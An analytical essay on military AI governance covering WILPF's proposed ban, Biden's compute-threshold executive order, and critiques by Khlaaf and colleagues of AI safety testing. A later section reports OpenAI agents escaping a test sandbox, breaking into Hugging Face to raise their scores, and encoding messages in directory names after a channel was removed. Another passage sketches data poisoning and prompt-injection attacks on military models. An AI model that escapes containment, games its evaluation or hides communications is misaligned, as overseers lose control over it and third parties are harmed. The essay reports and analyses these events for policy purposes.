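The money argument is much stronger for the start-ups than for the large companies. The $28 billion comes to $5.6 billion a year, whereas Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together took in almost $1 trillion in 2022. Military contracts were well under 1% of their revenue and can't be the main reason they developed AI. But a company like Anduril depends on governments that buy surveillance and weapons, and so do its investors.

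WILPF published newer figures for government spending in October 2025. Varella reported that the United States had approved a $1 trillion military budget, including $13.4 billion (about 1.3%) for AI systems. France planned to invest €2 billion in military AI by 2030, and Britain was spending £4 billion on autonomous systems. Varella also claimed that the heads of technology and arms companies develop AI only to maximise profits.

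Spending figures can't show that, because a company that sincerely believed it was defending democracy would sign the same contracts as one that cared only about money. Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens has called its products "just and moral", and he may mean it. Cases where money and principle conflict are better evidence. Google's decision in early 2025 to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance fits Varella's claim. The claim doesn't fit Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms a year later, which lost the company a large customer.

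Acheson's argument doesn't need the claim about motives. An executive with the best intentions would still lose money if governments banned the company's main product, and would probably lobby against the ban. But the argument does need evidence that such lobbying has weakened rules on military AI, and the submission offers little. It mentions Eric Schmidt's campaign to bring more engineers, software and AI into the armed forces (and misnames him Michael), but that campaign was about what the Pentagon should buy rather than how military AI should be regulated.

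### The words that disappeared

Acheson's most specific example of failing governance is the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had sent partner scientists new instructions that dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. A researcher at one partner organisation told the magazine that ignoring these issues could let algorithms discriminate by income or other characteristics without anyone checking.

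Acheson sees these instructions as part of a pattern in which the largest producers of AI refuse to correct bias. But a government agency issued them, and they did not forbid anyone to study fairness. They are better evidence that a new administration can quickly change what a safety body works on, which is a good reason not to rely on such bodies alone.

A ban would also depend on governments. A later administration could repeal a national law or withdraw from a treaty, although that would be slower and more noticeable than editing a list of skills.

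### Cheating, missile defence and medicine

A ban would constrain only the states that complied with it. The submission calls on each government to stop using military AI and to pursue a global prohibition, but it doesn't discuss cheating or verification. A total ban would also be harder to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons, because the same model can draw up a delivery schedule or a list of targets. Inspectors would have to examine office computers as well as drones.

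WILPF comes closest to answering the objection that states would cheat on a ban when it argues that they would give up very little by accepting one. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) told a meeting at the UN that October that there was no evidence for the supposed benefits of military AI, "just assertions". If that is true, a state that cheated would gain little, and the others could safely keep their promises.

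But the submission also says that AI helps advanced armed forces kill "more efficiently". Both statements can be true if AI is bad at telling civilians from fighters but still helps an army win. In that case, the state that cared least about civilians would gain the most from breaking the ban, and a state that kept its word would have to face it. Acheson doesn't answer this case, which is the hardest one for WILPF.

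Acheson has experience campaigning for a treaty without the strongest states. Acheson helps steer the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty it campaigned for. The treaty's supporters hope to make the weapons shameful to own. The same approach might work for software that picks people to kill, but people are less likely to see a program that civilian offices use every day as shameful.

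The submission makes no exception for defence or medicine either. Read literally, it would ban software that helps a ship's crew shoot down a missile or an army surgeon read a scan. The arguments about emotion and bias have little force against missile defence, because the target is a missile and not a person. There is also good reason to expect the medical software to help, since software that reads scans well in a civilian hospital should also do so in a military one. WILPF could reply that exceptions grow, and point to Anduril. That is a reason to draw exceptions narrowly, but refusing them altogether would lead to deaths that the submission doesn't take into account.

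Civilian relief work is less of a problem for a ban on military AI. The ban would not cover Project Jetson, for example, which the UN refugee agency developed to predict where displaced people in Somalia would move. *Feminist Technology Diplomacy* (2024), by Elise Stephenson and Isobel Barry of the Global Institute for Women's Leadership, describes the project.

### Feminists who disagree

Stephenson and Barry share WILPF's dislike of the AI race and want AI development to be fairer, slower and more consensual. They propose regulating AI and having feminists build their own systems, such as AymurAI, an Argentinian project that measures gender-based violence. They acknowledge that some strands of feminism are fundamentally opposed to military AI, but treat that opposition as one feminist view among several.

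In July 2022 a group of Ukrainian feminists posed a harder challenge with *The Right to Resist*, a manifesto that defended armed resistance to Russia's invasion and distinguished violence that oppresses people from violence in self-defence. It contradicts WILPF's opposition to war as such, though it wasn't about AI. A country fighting a larger army has an obvious reason to want weapons that spare its own soldiers. Heller (2023) lists this protection, along with precision and speed, among the advantages that drive the race for autonomous weapons. Acheson worries that protecting soldiers makes governments readier to start wars, but this has little bearing on a country that has already been invaded.

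The submission mentions Ukraine only as a place where companies have deployed AI-powered drones and where the harm of such technology is visible. It doesn't say what Ukrainians should use instead. Acheson does argue that people who won't renounce war should at least have humans make any decision to use force. Ukraine could follow that rule with human-piloted drones, but it would be at a disadvantage if Russia didn't follow it too.

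Governments with feminist foreign policies have not generally renounced military force. Sweden adopted the first such policy in 2014 and applied to join NATO in 2022, while the policy was still in place. Germany was arming Ukraine when its foreign ministry said in its 2023 guidelines that feminist foreign policy was not the same as pacifism. France, which Conway lists among the countries that followed Sweden's example, set up a military AI agency in 2024 with a budget of €300 million a year.

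According to Varella, Jennifer Menninger of WILPF's German section argues that autonomous weapons would not fit the goals of any feminist foreign policy, because such a policy should dismantle structures of power and work for peace. Her argument is about what "feminist foreign policy" ought to mean, and the governments that use the phrase evidently mean something else.

WILPF has meanwhile supported narrower demands so that it can work with others. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots seeks would cover only autonomous weapons. The June 2026 statement on AI in warfare covers only targeting and strikes, so armies could still use AI in their hospitals and warehouses.

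## Why AI policy watched for bioweapons and not for military targeting

The first broad US rules for advanced AI addressed a different danger from the one that alarmed WILPF and ICRAC. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order that made companies report on their largest models, partly so the government would learn early if one could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The order did not require anyone to report how armed forces used the same models. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. By then critics had responded to the order with their most detailed argument about what AI policy leaves out.

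### What the order counted

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model gets better at predicting its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations.

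The order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, about 17 times as many. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in less than 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

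Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A model above the threshold was still legal, but the company had to tell the government about its training plans, its security and the results of its safety tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

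The order gave three examples of how a model might be dangerous: it could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It paid particular attention to biological weapons, calling for a study by the National Academies and a plan for screening orders of synthetic DNA. There was good reason for this, because a pathogen can reproduce and spread by itself. A small group with the right skills could do enormous harm without the material for a nuclear bomb, which governments guard closely. A chatbot that taught those skills would remove one of the main obstacles to such an attack.

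### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker objected that a "fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) had hidden a use of AI that was already killing people. That use was ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), the military work of finding and tracking targets.

Critics noted that almost no existing model had reached the compute thresholds for reporting, and that some smaller models performed as well as larger ones. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, for example, a model as capable as one that used 10^26 operations would need only about 10^25 two years later, and its maker would not have to report it.

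The second point is better than the first, because the order was meant to cover the next generation of models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 crossed the threshold in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

The order missed military uses mainly because it required companies to report what they had trained and how they had tested it, but not what their customers did with it. Khlaaf and colleagues also said that the narrow thresholds in effect exempted military uses, but a threshold of 10^24 would have covered many more models without revealing any military use. No plausible threshold would catch a small, specialised program that rates people by their phone records.

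Their case against relying on secret model weights (the finished parameters, which anyone who has a copy can run) is also overstated. They call discussions about publishing weights "futile" because attackers can extract training data and parameters by questioning a model. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the experiments they cite, extracted only a single layer. Another method is to train a new model on the old one's answers, which has become a serious commercial problem. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in July 2026 the US government said it would look into accusations that Chinese developers were copying American models this way. Still, someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and can strip out its safeguards, so the weights are worth protecting.

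### Personal data and targeting

The most original part of the argument is about personal data. Foundation models learn partly from information about ordinary people, which developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Researchers have extracted some of it from models, and no method reliably removes it. One study that Khlaaf and colleagues cite found that making a model "unlearn" something can help an attacker reconstruct it. Meanwhile, contractors were offering commercial AI to armed forces. Primer advertised software that would write targeting reports from public sources, and Microsoft suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise things on a battlefield.

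They infer from this that personal data inside a commercial model could help an army, including a hostile one, find and target people. They want policymakers to treat such data as a proliferation risk, as policymakers already treat information about making weapons.

The leaks and the sales pitches are well documented, but *Mind the Gap* doesn't describe a case in which an army extracted personal data from a foundation model and used it to choose a target. Lavender and the Gospel relied on personal data, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. Microsoft's proposal was about generated images. A hostile intelligence service would also have easier ways to get personal data, such as buying location records from a broker.

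Their closest example is a demonstration with Meta's smart glasses, in which a face-recognition service found web pages about a stranger and a language model read them to work out the person's name and job. Khlaaf and colleagues say that such uses are therefore "no longer hypothetical". But the personal details came from the web pages, so removing personal data from the model's training would have changed very little. The demonstration points to a different danger, which is that a model can read huge amounts of material quickly and so makes any collection of personal data more useful to whoever holds it. Khlaaf and colleagues' proposal to restrict the sale and transfer of personal data would help with that.

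### New ways to attack an army

Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that commercial models would make armed forces easier to attack. An enemy can plant misleading material on websites that developers will later scrape, or bribe one of the many workers who grade a model's answers during training. It can also attack a model already in use. For example, if an army uses a model to summarise social media posts from a war zone, the enemy could publish posts with instructions that make the model leave out any mention of a certain bridge.

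Military engineers normally guard against sabotage by documenting where every component came from, a practice called traceability. Developers of commercial models can't do this for billions of web pages and thousands of anonymous workers.

This is the best-supported part of *Mind the Gap*. The US Navy's chief information officer had already advised against operational use of commercial models because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". In July 2026 AI Now Institute published "Friendly Fire", a demonstration that AI agents meant to scan code for security holes could be tricked into running an attacker's code. A real military system's exposure depends on what it reads. A closed network with vetted data gives an enemy fewer openings, but a model poisoned in training would still be compromised there.

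Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it "may be necessary" to keep military AI and personal data apart from commercial models. They caution that a model built only for the armed forces would still make mistakes and might still leak, and they ask policymakers to find out whether such models would be any better.

A peace group might not want military AI to be separated from commercial models. A secure military model could still pick people to kill, and the army would no longer depend on a company that might refuse. Anthropic could set conditions for the Pentagon only because the Pentagon wanted a commercial product.

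### How hypothetical was the danger?

In 2024 it was reasonable to call AI-assisted CBRN weapons hypothetical. *Mind the Gap* cites work by RAND, an American research institute, whose researchers had asked teams to plan biological attacks. Plans from the teams with chatbots were not significantly more workable than plans from the teams with only the internet.

The companies became more worried in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

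These decisions were made under uncertainty, and laboratory evidence has been less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI finished the core tasks, compared with almost 7% of those with only the internet. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. Nobody has publicly documented a CBRN attack that depended on a foundation model.

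Attacks are therefore still "hypothetical," but that's a poor reason to stop watching for them. Nuclear engineers, whose methods Khlaaf recommends, plan for meltdowns that have never happened at their plant. As an illustration with invented numbers, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people means an average of 10,000 deaths a year, which would justify a lot of prevention.

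Khlaaf would ask what the one-in-a-thousand figure is based on. In September 2026 she told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, in remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute. Engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record for AI-assisted bioweapons. Without one, it is hard to say how much attention AI-assisted bioweapons deserve, and the possibility of such weapons is no reason to ignore targeting systems that armies already use.

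Khlaaf and colleagues wrote mainly about the order's concern with CBRN weapons, but the order also named cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, and later events have supported those two concerns more. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as a "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face that same month.

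### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI switched off its models' usual safeguards against hacking to test how well they could exploit software flaws. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company put the models in an isolated environment connected only to an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, got into other OpenAI systems and from there reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to the test, broke in, and took information that helped them score higher.

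OpenAI had already had a warning early that month, when it discovered that its agents were leaving one another messages in files and took away their ability to post them. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents then created directories and used the directory names as messages. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI. It also cites Bloomberg's sources, who said the models had done in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

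Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, blamed the company. The day after OpenAI's admission, she objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". In The New Daily's *‘Warning shot’: The OpenAI cybersecurity attack exposes a terrifying prospect* (2026), she said that people were confusing autonomy with "faulty reward functions", meaning that training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. She told Booth that sandboxes, the software enclosures for such tests, are "notoriously insecure", and that this one wasn't sealed if it could download packages. Nuclear plants, by comparison, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

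She explained her view at greater length in September, in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). OpenAI, she argued, had trained agents to hack and to work together, given them an impossible task, put them in an insecure environment and failed to watch them. She thought the agents' messages might simply imitate the hackers' forums of the early 2000s. Talk of scheming machines, in her view, helped OpenAI by making the models look powerful and the company less responsible. She also criticised METR for drawing conclusions about the agents' motives without the system logs.

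Much of the evidence about security supports her. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying of some of the other accounts the agents had reached that "the front door was left open". OpenAI had not applied the guardrails from its public products to the test, though its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they would have recognised the incident as unsafe.

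But negligence doesn't rule out a loss of control. A driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame for the crash, but has still lost control of the car. OpenAI had told the agents to do well on a test, not to attack another company, and they found a new way to exchange messages after OpenAI removed the old one. Whatever its cause, that behaviour is close to the evasion of human oversight that the 2023 order described. Shea-Blymyer himself told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI "did this hack all by itself".

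Khlaaf's position is closer to that of the researchers she criticises than one might expect from the argument over "rogue". She told PBS that AI could have a runaway, catastrophic effect, as a badly built reactor can, and that she had proposed nuclear-level rules while at OpenAI. They mainly disagree about whether ordinary engineering will be enough. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it's impossible to patch every escape route a creative AI might find. Better security would probably have stopped these agents, but that's weaker evidence that it would stop more capable ones.

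She also wants companies to spend less effort on teaching models to exploit flaws and more on detecting attacks and writing secure code. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that nobody can enable the defence without also enabling the attack. The incident partly supports this. According to Platformer, restrictions on American models' hacking abilities kept Hugging Face from using them to defend itself, so it turned to Chinese ones. Khlaaf's proposal could still favour defenders, since writing secure code mainly helps them.

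OpenAI didn't have to tell the public about any of this. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that this applies only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The New York bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said that the legislature's version would have covered the break-in, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

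### Did one worry displace the other?

Khlaaf and colleagues say that the focus on CBRN weapons "occluded" the debate about ISTAR. The 2023 order did treat the two subjects very differently. It had a whole section of tasks and deadlines on CBRN threats, but for military AI it asked officials to draft a separate memorandum within 270 days.

That request also shows that the White House was paying attention to military AI. Biden issued the memorandum in October 2024, the same month as *Mind the Gap*. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons dated from 2012. These rules were separate from the civilian ones because the armed forces were to apply them to themselves.

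The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Yet the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It regulates face-recognition software sold to the police, for example, but not the same software sold only to an army.

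The European Commission included a military exemption in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. That was more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out and well before lawmakers began to worry that chatbots might help people make bioweapons, so that worry can't have caused the exemption. The official reasons were that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states and that international law is the better place for rules on lethal force. The second reason looks weak after the November 2026 conference in Geneva, where states couldn't even agree to negotiate such rules for autonomous weapons.

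The comparison suggests that American policy would have treated military targeting separately even if nobody had worried about bioweapons. Governments fear that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen, so they have good reason to make companies test for it. They do military targeting themselves, and are less eager to regulate it. The Trump administration's June 2026 order fits this pattern. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order prioritizes defending military computer systems against cyberattack, which protects the armed forces from other people's AI.

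Displacement could still explain part of the gap. Researchers, journalists and legislators have limited time, and a government that tests for bioweapons can say it is dealing with AI's dangers to national security. But *Mind the Gap* doesn't identify a proposal on targeting that officials dropped in favour of one on CBRN weapons, and it leaves open whether they excluded ISTAR deliberately or didn't think of it.

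Secrecy probably did more to steer researchers away from targeting. Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about pathogens and publish the answers, but armies keep their targeting records secret. Journalists and campaigners have kept trying to get around this secrecy. In July 2026, AI Now and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, on the use of error-prone AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

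## The charge that AI companies have redefined safety

Under the 2023 order, the government would have learned about a model's dangers mainly from the developer's own tests. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published in April 2025, Khlaaf and West argue that such tests do not show that a system is safe as aviation or nuclear engineers use the word. They accuse AI companies and AI safety research groups of "safety revisionism", which means keeping engineering terms such as "safety case" but loosening their meanings. They fear that officials who hear these familiar terms will approve military systems that have only "a veneer of safety".

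### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Their account of his method centres on two terms. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society or person will accept, and a risk threshold is the level of exposure above which somebody has to act.

A town might tolerate a chemical plant, for the sake of the jobs, as long as the plant is no more dangerous than the town's traffic. This condition is the town's risk tolerance. If traffic kills one resident in 20,000 each year, the threshold for the plant is also one in 20,000 each year. Engineers can estimate whether the plant would stay below that threshold, but Starr left public decision-makers to set both the tolerance and the threshold.

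Starr also distinguished between measuring harm by its total and measuring it by how much each individual suffers. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for a day lose between them. A society that cares about individuals will still consider the first case worse, because each further day harms the victim more than the last. Starr thought that autocracies and armed forces gave too much weight to totals, while democracies used a mixture of the two measures. Khlaaf and West believe that American AI policy is moving towards the use of totals as it becomes more military.

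*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed numerical limits for nuclear power. The upper limit was 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, roughly the level of the everyday risks that people accept. Starr set the design target much lower, to allow for errors in the engineers' estimates. Khlaaf and West give that target as both 10^-8 and 0.1 deaths a year per million people, a mistake they copied from Starr's abstract. The two figures don't match, because 10^-8 of a million is 0.01. Starr probably meant 10^-8, which is the target given in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), a review that RAND carried out for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

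The same review complicates Khlaaf and West's history, in which Cold War America settled its risk thresholds and then kept to them. Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 safety criteria from the previous ten years and found little consensus. The proposed limits on how often a reactor core might melt differed by a factor of 9,000. Reactor makers and an industry association proposed some of the criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed reactors, had not yet put a number on "adequate" or "reasonable" safety, although dozens of reactors were already running.

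The commission then settled the matter in public. According to the NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, the commission sponsored two public workshops in 1981 and held four public meetings in 1982, followed by a two-year evaluation. The nuclear precedent therefore supports Khlaaf and West's view of who should decide, but it also shows that a country may use a technology for decades before deciding. These goals were for power stations, so they don't show that the United States held its nuclear weapons programme to limits the public had chosen.

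### What a safety case is for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose a regulator decides that a reactor's emergency shutdown may fail at most once in 1,000 times it is needed. In the safety case, the operator would list the ways the shutdown could fail, such as a jammed control rod or a dead sensor, and work out what each failure would lead to. The operator would then use test results and maintenance records to show that the overall failure rate stays within the limit. Reviewers would look for "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support the claim. A reactor of a different design would need its own safety case.

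A safety target has to be set before a system is assessed against it, and Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind reversed this order. The first version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without added safeguards, for example by significantly helping a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. For some models the company planned a "safety case with red team validation", in which it would set a target for the strength of its safeguards "based on a safety case" and release the model once the safeguards met it. Khlaaf and West argue that a safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets a target, so it can't also be the source of that target.

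They are right about that version, but it was already out of date when their paper appeared. Two months earlier, on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had redefined a safety case as "an assessable argument" that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, which is much closer to what engineers mean by the term. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps this definition and requires a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached a critical level.

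Khlaaf and West's more important complaint still applies. The company puts no number on "acceptable" and leaves the decision to an internal "governance function". In 2024 it spoke of keeping incidents "below a prespecified amount", but it didn't specify one and has since dropped the phrase. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the latest changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with "limited external accountability". Other developers work in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies and puts capability thresholds first among their common elements.

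When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may also consider what its rivals have released. If another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, the company can judge that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single company, since a criminal could use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, the one with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them. A nuclear regulator would not license an unsafe reactor because a less safe one was already running. Google DeepMind says that some safeguards will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on common limits, and this is a good argument for doing so.

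Such limits would also need to cover more than the company's current list of severe risks. The list includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but not an army's use of a model to choose targets.

### Red-teaming, verification and validation

In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use "red teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model so they can train it not to give them. Khlaaf and West think the closest engineering method is stress testing, in which testers feed a system extreme or unusual inputs to see how it fails. They object that AI red teams usually work without a specific use in mind, and so can't know which answers would be dangerous. Wrongly saying that a bridge is open is harmless in a chat about holidays, but it could kill people if the model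 is planning a military convoy's route.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job in the real world without unacceptable risk. Khlaaf and West cite a report that Israel estimated how many civilians an attack in Gaza might harm from the number of phones connected to nearby cell towers. A program like that could pass verification by counting phones perfectly, but it would fail validation because phones run out of power and small children don't have them.

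The problem gets worse when one program relies on another's output. Israeli forces have reportedly used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and the results can influence which targets other software recommends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the transcript is right 95% of the time, the judgement about who is a militant 90% of the time, and the location 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three will be right only about 81% of the time.

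### Failure rates and accuracy scores

Khlaaf and West illustrate a proper threshold with a table of safety integrity levels, which grade how reliably a protective function must work. A "demand" is an occasion when the function is needed. The third column here shows what each level means over 1,000 demands.

| Level | Chance of failure on each demand | Failures in 1,000 demands | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
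|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 |

The right level depends on the danger and on how much of it people will tolerate. If the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously once a year, and the authorities will accept one explosion in 2,000 years, the safety valve may fail only once in every 2,000 times it is needed, or 0.05% of the time. That makes it a level 3 function. A level 1 valve would allow an explosion every 10 to 100 years.

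Proving that a failure rate is low can take a lot of testing. After n realistic tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show by testing alone that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure.

An AI model's accuracy score can't be read in the same way, because it counts every mistake equally, whereas a failure rate covers one particular dangerous failure. A level 1 function works 90% to 99% of the time, but a model doesn't qualify just by getting 95% of its test questions right. In the earlier hypothetical territory of a million adults, the software flagged 9,000 of the 10,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. It classified 98.9% of the population correctly, slightly below the 99% that a program flagging nobody would score, even though most of the people it flagged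 were civilians.

A model's score on exam questions is also weak evidence of how often it will fail on a noisy recording of a dialect it has rarely encountered. Unlike a worn valve, which fails roughly at random, an AI model may fail consistently on particular inputs. An enemy who finds such an input can use it repeatedly, and the failure rate on it may be close to 100%.

### Task Force Lima

Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to develop a way of evaluating foundation models for defence. By November 2023 it was exploring more than 180 possible uses of generative AI. Safety engineers would want separate requirements for each use, because a tool that drafts press releases and one that summarises intelligence about a target can fail in very different ways. According to Khlaaf and West, the task force evaluated general capabilities instead. Its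 work led to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, meant for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and the Pentagon gave few details of how the cell would test anything.

This is weak evidence that the testing was bad. Khlaaf and West do not name a system that failed after the task force approved it, and an experiment is a reasonable way to find faults as long as nobody relies on the results. But the public can't tell whether the Pentagon went beyond experiments, and under Starr's approach the public would need to know that before deciding how much risk to accept.

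Their claim that technologists have taken over the decision about how much risk to accept fits some cases better than others. AI companies do choose the thresholds in their own frameworks. But Hegseth, a member of the government, chose a high tolerance for risk when he told Pentagon officials in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. A rule that experts should leave such choices to public officials would not have stopped him. The wider democratic deliberation that Khlaaf and West call for might have, if it had led Congress to set a limit first.

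### The case for testing capabilities

A general-purpose model has no specific use, so AI developers have a good reason not to begin with one. Khlaaf and West compare AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against requirements for that type of aircraft. But a developer finishes training a model before anyone knows whether customers will use it to write software, translate letters or analyse intelligence.

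A capability test can rule out some dangers for all of these uses. If even skilled testers can't get a model to give useful help with a biological weapon, it probably doesn't matter who the customers are. Google DeepMind applies this reasoning when it treats a model below all its capability levels as acceptable to release. The reasoning works for deliberate misuse but not for accidents, since a model too weak to design a pathogen can still mistranslate a ceasefire order.

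So both kinds of test are needed. A developer can check a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and an army that wants to use the model for a particular task can then make a safety case for that task. Khlaaf and West accept that capability evaluations can be constructive if done systematically. They object to replacing the safety case with these evaluations, and the argument for capability testing doesn't justify doing so.

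Loss of control is harder to fit into their approach. Engineers know how often pumps fail, and a pump doesn't behave differently during an inspection, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might. Google DeepMind checks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. The company has no failure rate for this, and says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

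Khlaaf and West called such dangers speculative, a claim that became harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the break-in also supports their demand for ordinary engineering, because a safety case for that capability test would have had to cover what the agents could reach if they escaped.

Nuclear engineers' risk estimates were also less reliable than the comparison with AI suggests. The Reactor Safety Study, the most extensive assessment available in 1982, had put the chance of a core melt at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. Solomon and Nelson report that by then the estimates had risen to between 4 and 8 in 10,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that means a core melt every 12 to 25 years instead of every 200. But because the original number was published, other experts could check and correct it, which is much harder to do with a company's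 private judgement that a risk is "acceptable".

A threshold can also come from comparing AI with the people who do the job now. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They add that the literature on nuclear risk made no such comparison, since people can't do the work of a reactor. But regulators did compare reactors with other ways of generating electricity. One NRC proposal that Solomon and Nelson list would have made the risks of nuclear power consistent with those of the alternatives.

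People who live where an army is choosing targets have good reason to care whether its software makes more mistakes than its analysts. Khlaaf and West are right that counting mistakes isn't enough, because a faulty model can repeat the same mistake everywhere the army uses it, while different analysts tend to make different ones. The comparison is still worth making, but it should be made carefully.

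### If the weapons worked

Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the standards that armed forces already apply to other equipment. They write that proper testing should prevent casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries" within international humanitarian law. They also warn that lower standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The AI Now Institute emphasized the danger to American national security when it announced the paper.

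Other critics of military AI reject that goal. Suchman disputes that security comes from military dominance, and WILPF wants armies to give up AI. They could agree with Khlaaf and West that a targeting system is unsafe but disagree with them about whether anyone should try to make it safer.

The appeal to national security has the advantage that a general can't dismiss it as pacifism. Securitizing speakers usually invoke a danger to the nation to suspend the ordinary checks, while Khlaaf and West invoke one to keep them. But they still present safety as a way of staying ahead of China. An official who accepts safety rules for that reason has little reason to keep them when a shortcut seems to offer a bigger lead.

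The two groups of critics also define weapon failure differently. By the standards of reliability engineering, a system that kills the intended person 9,999 times out of 10,000 is a great success. Acheson would probably consider it worse than a less reliable one, because it still kills people and removes the soldier who might have refused to shoot.

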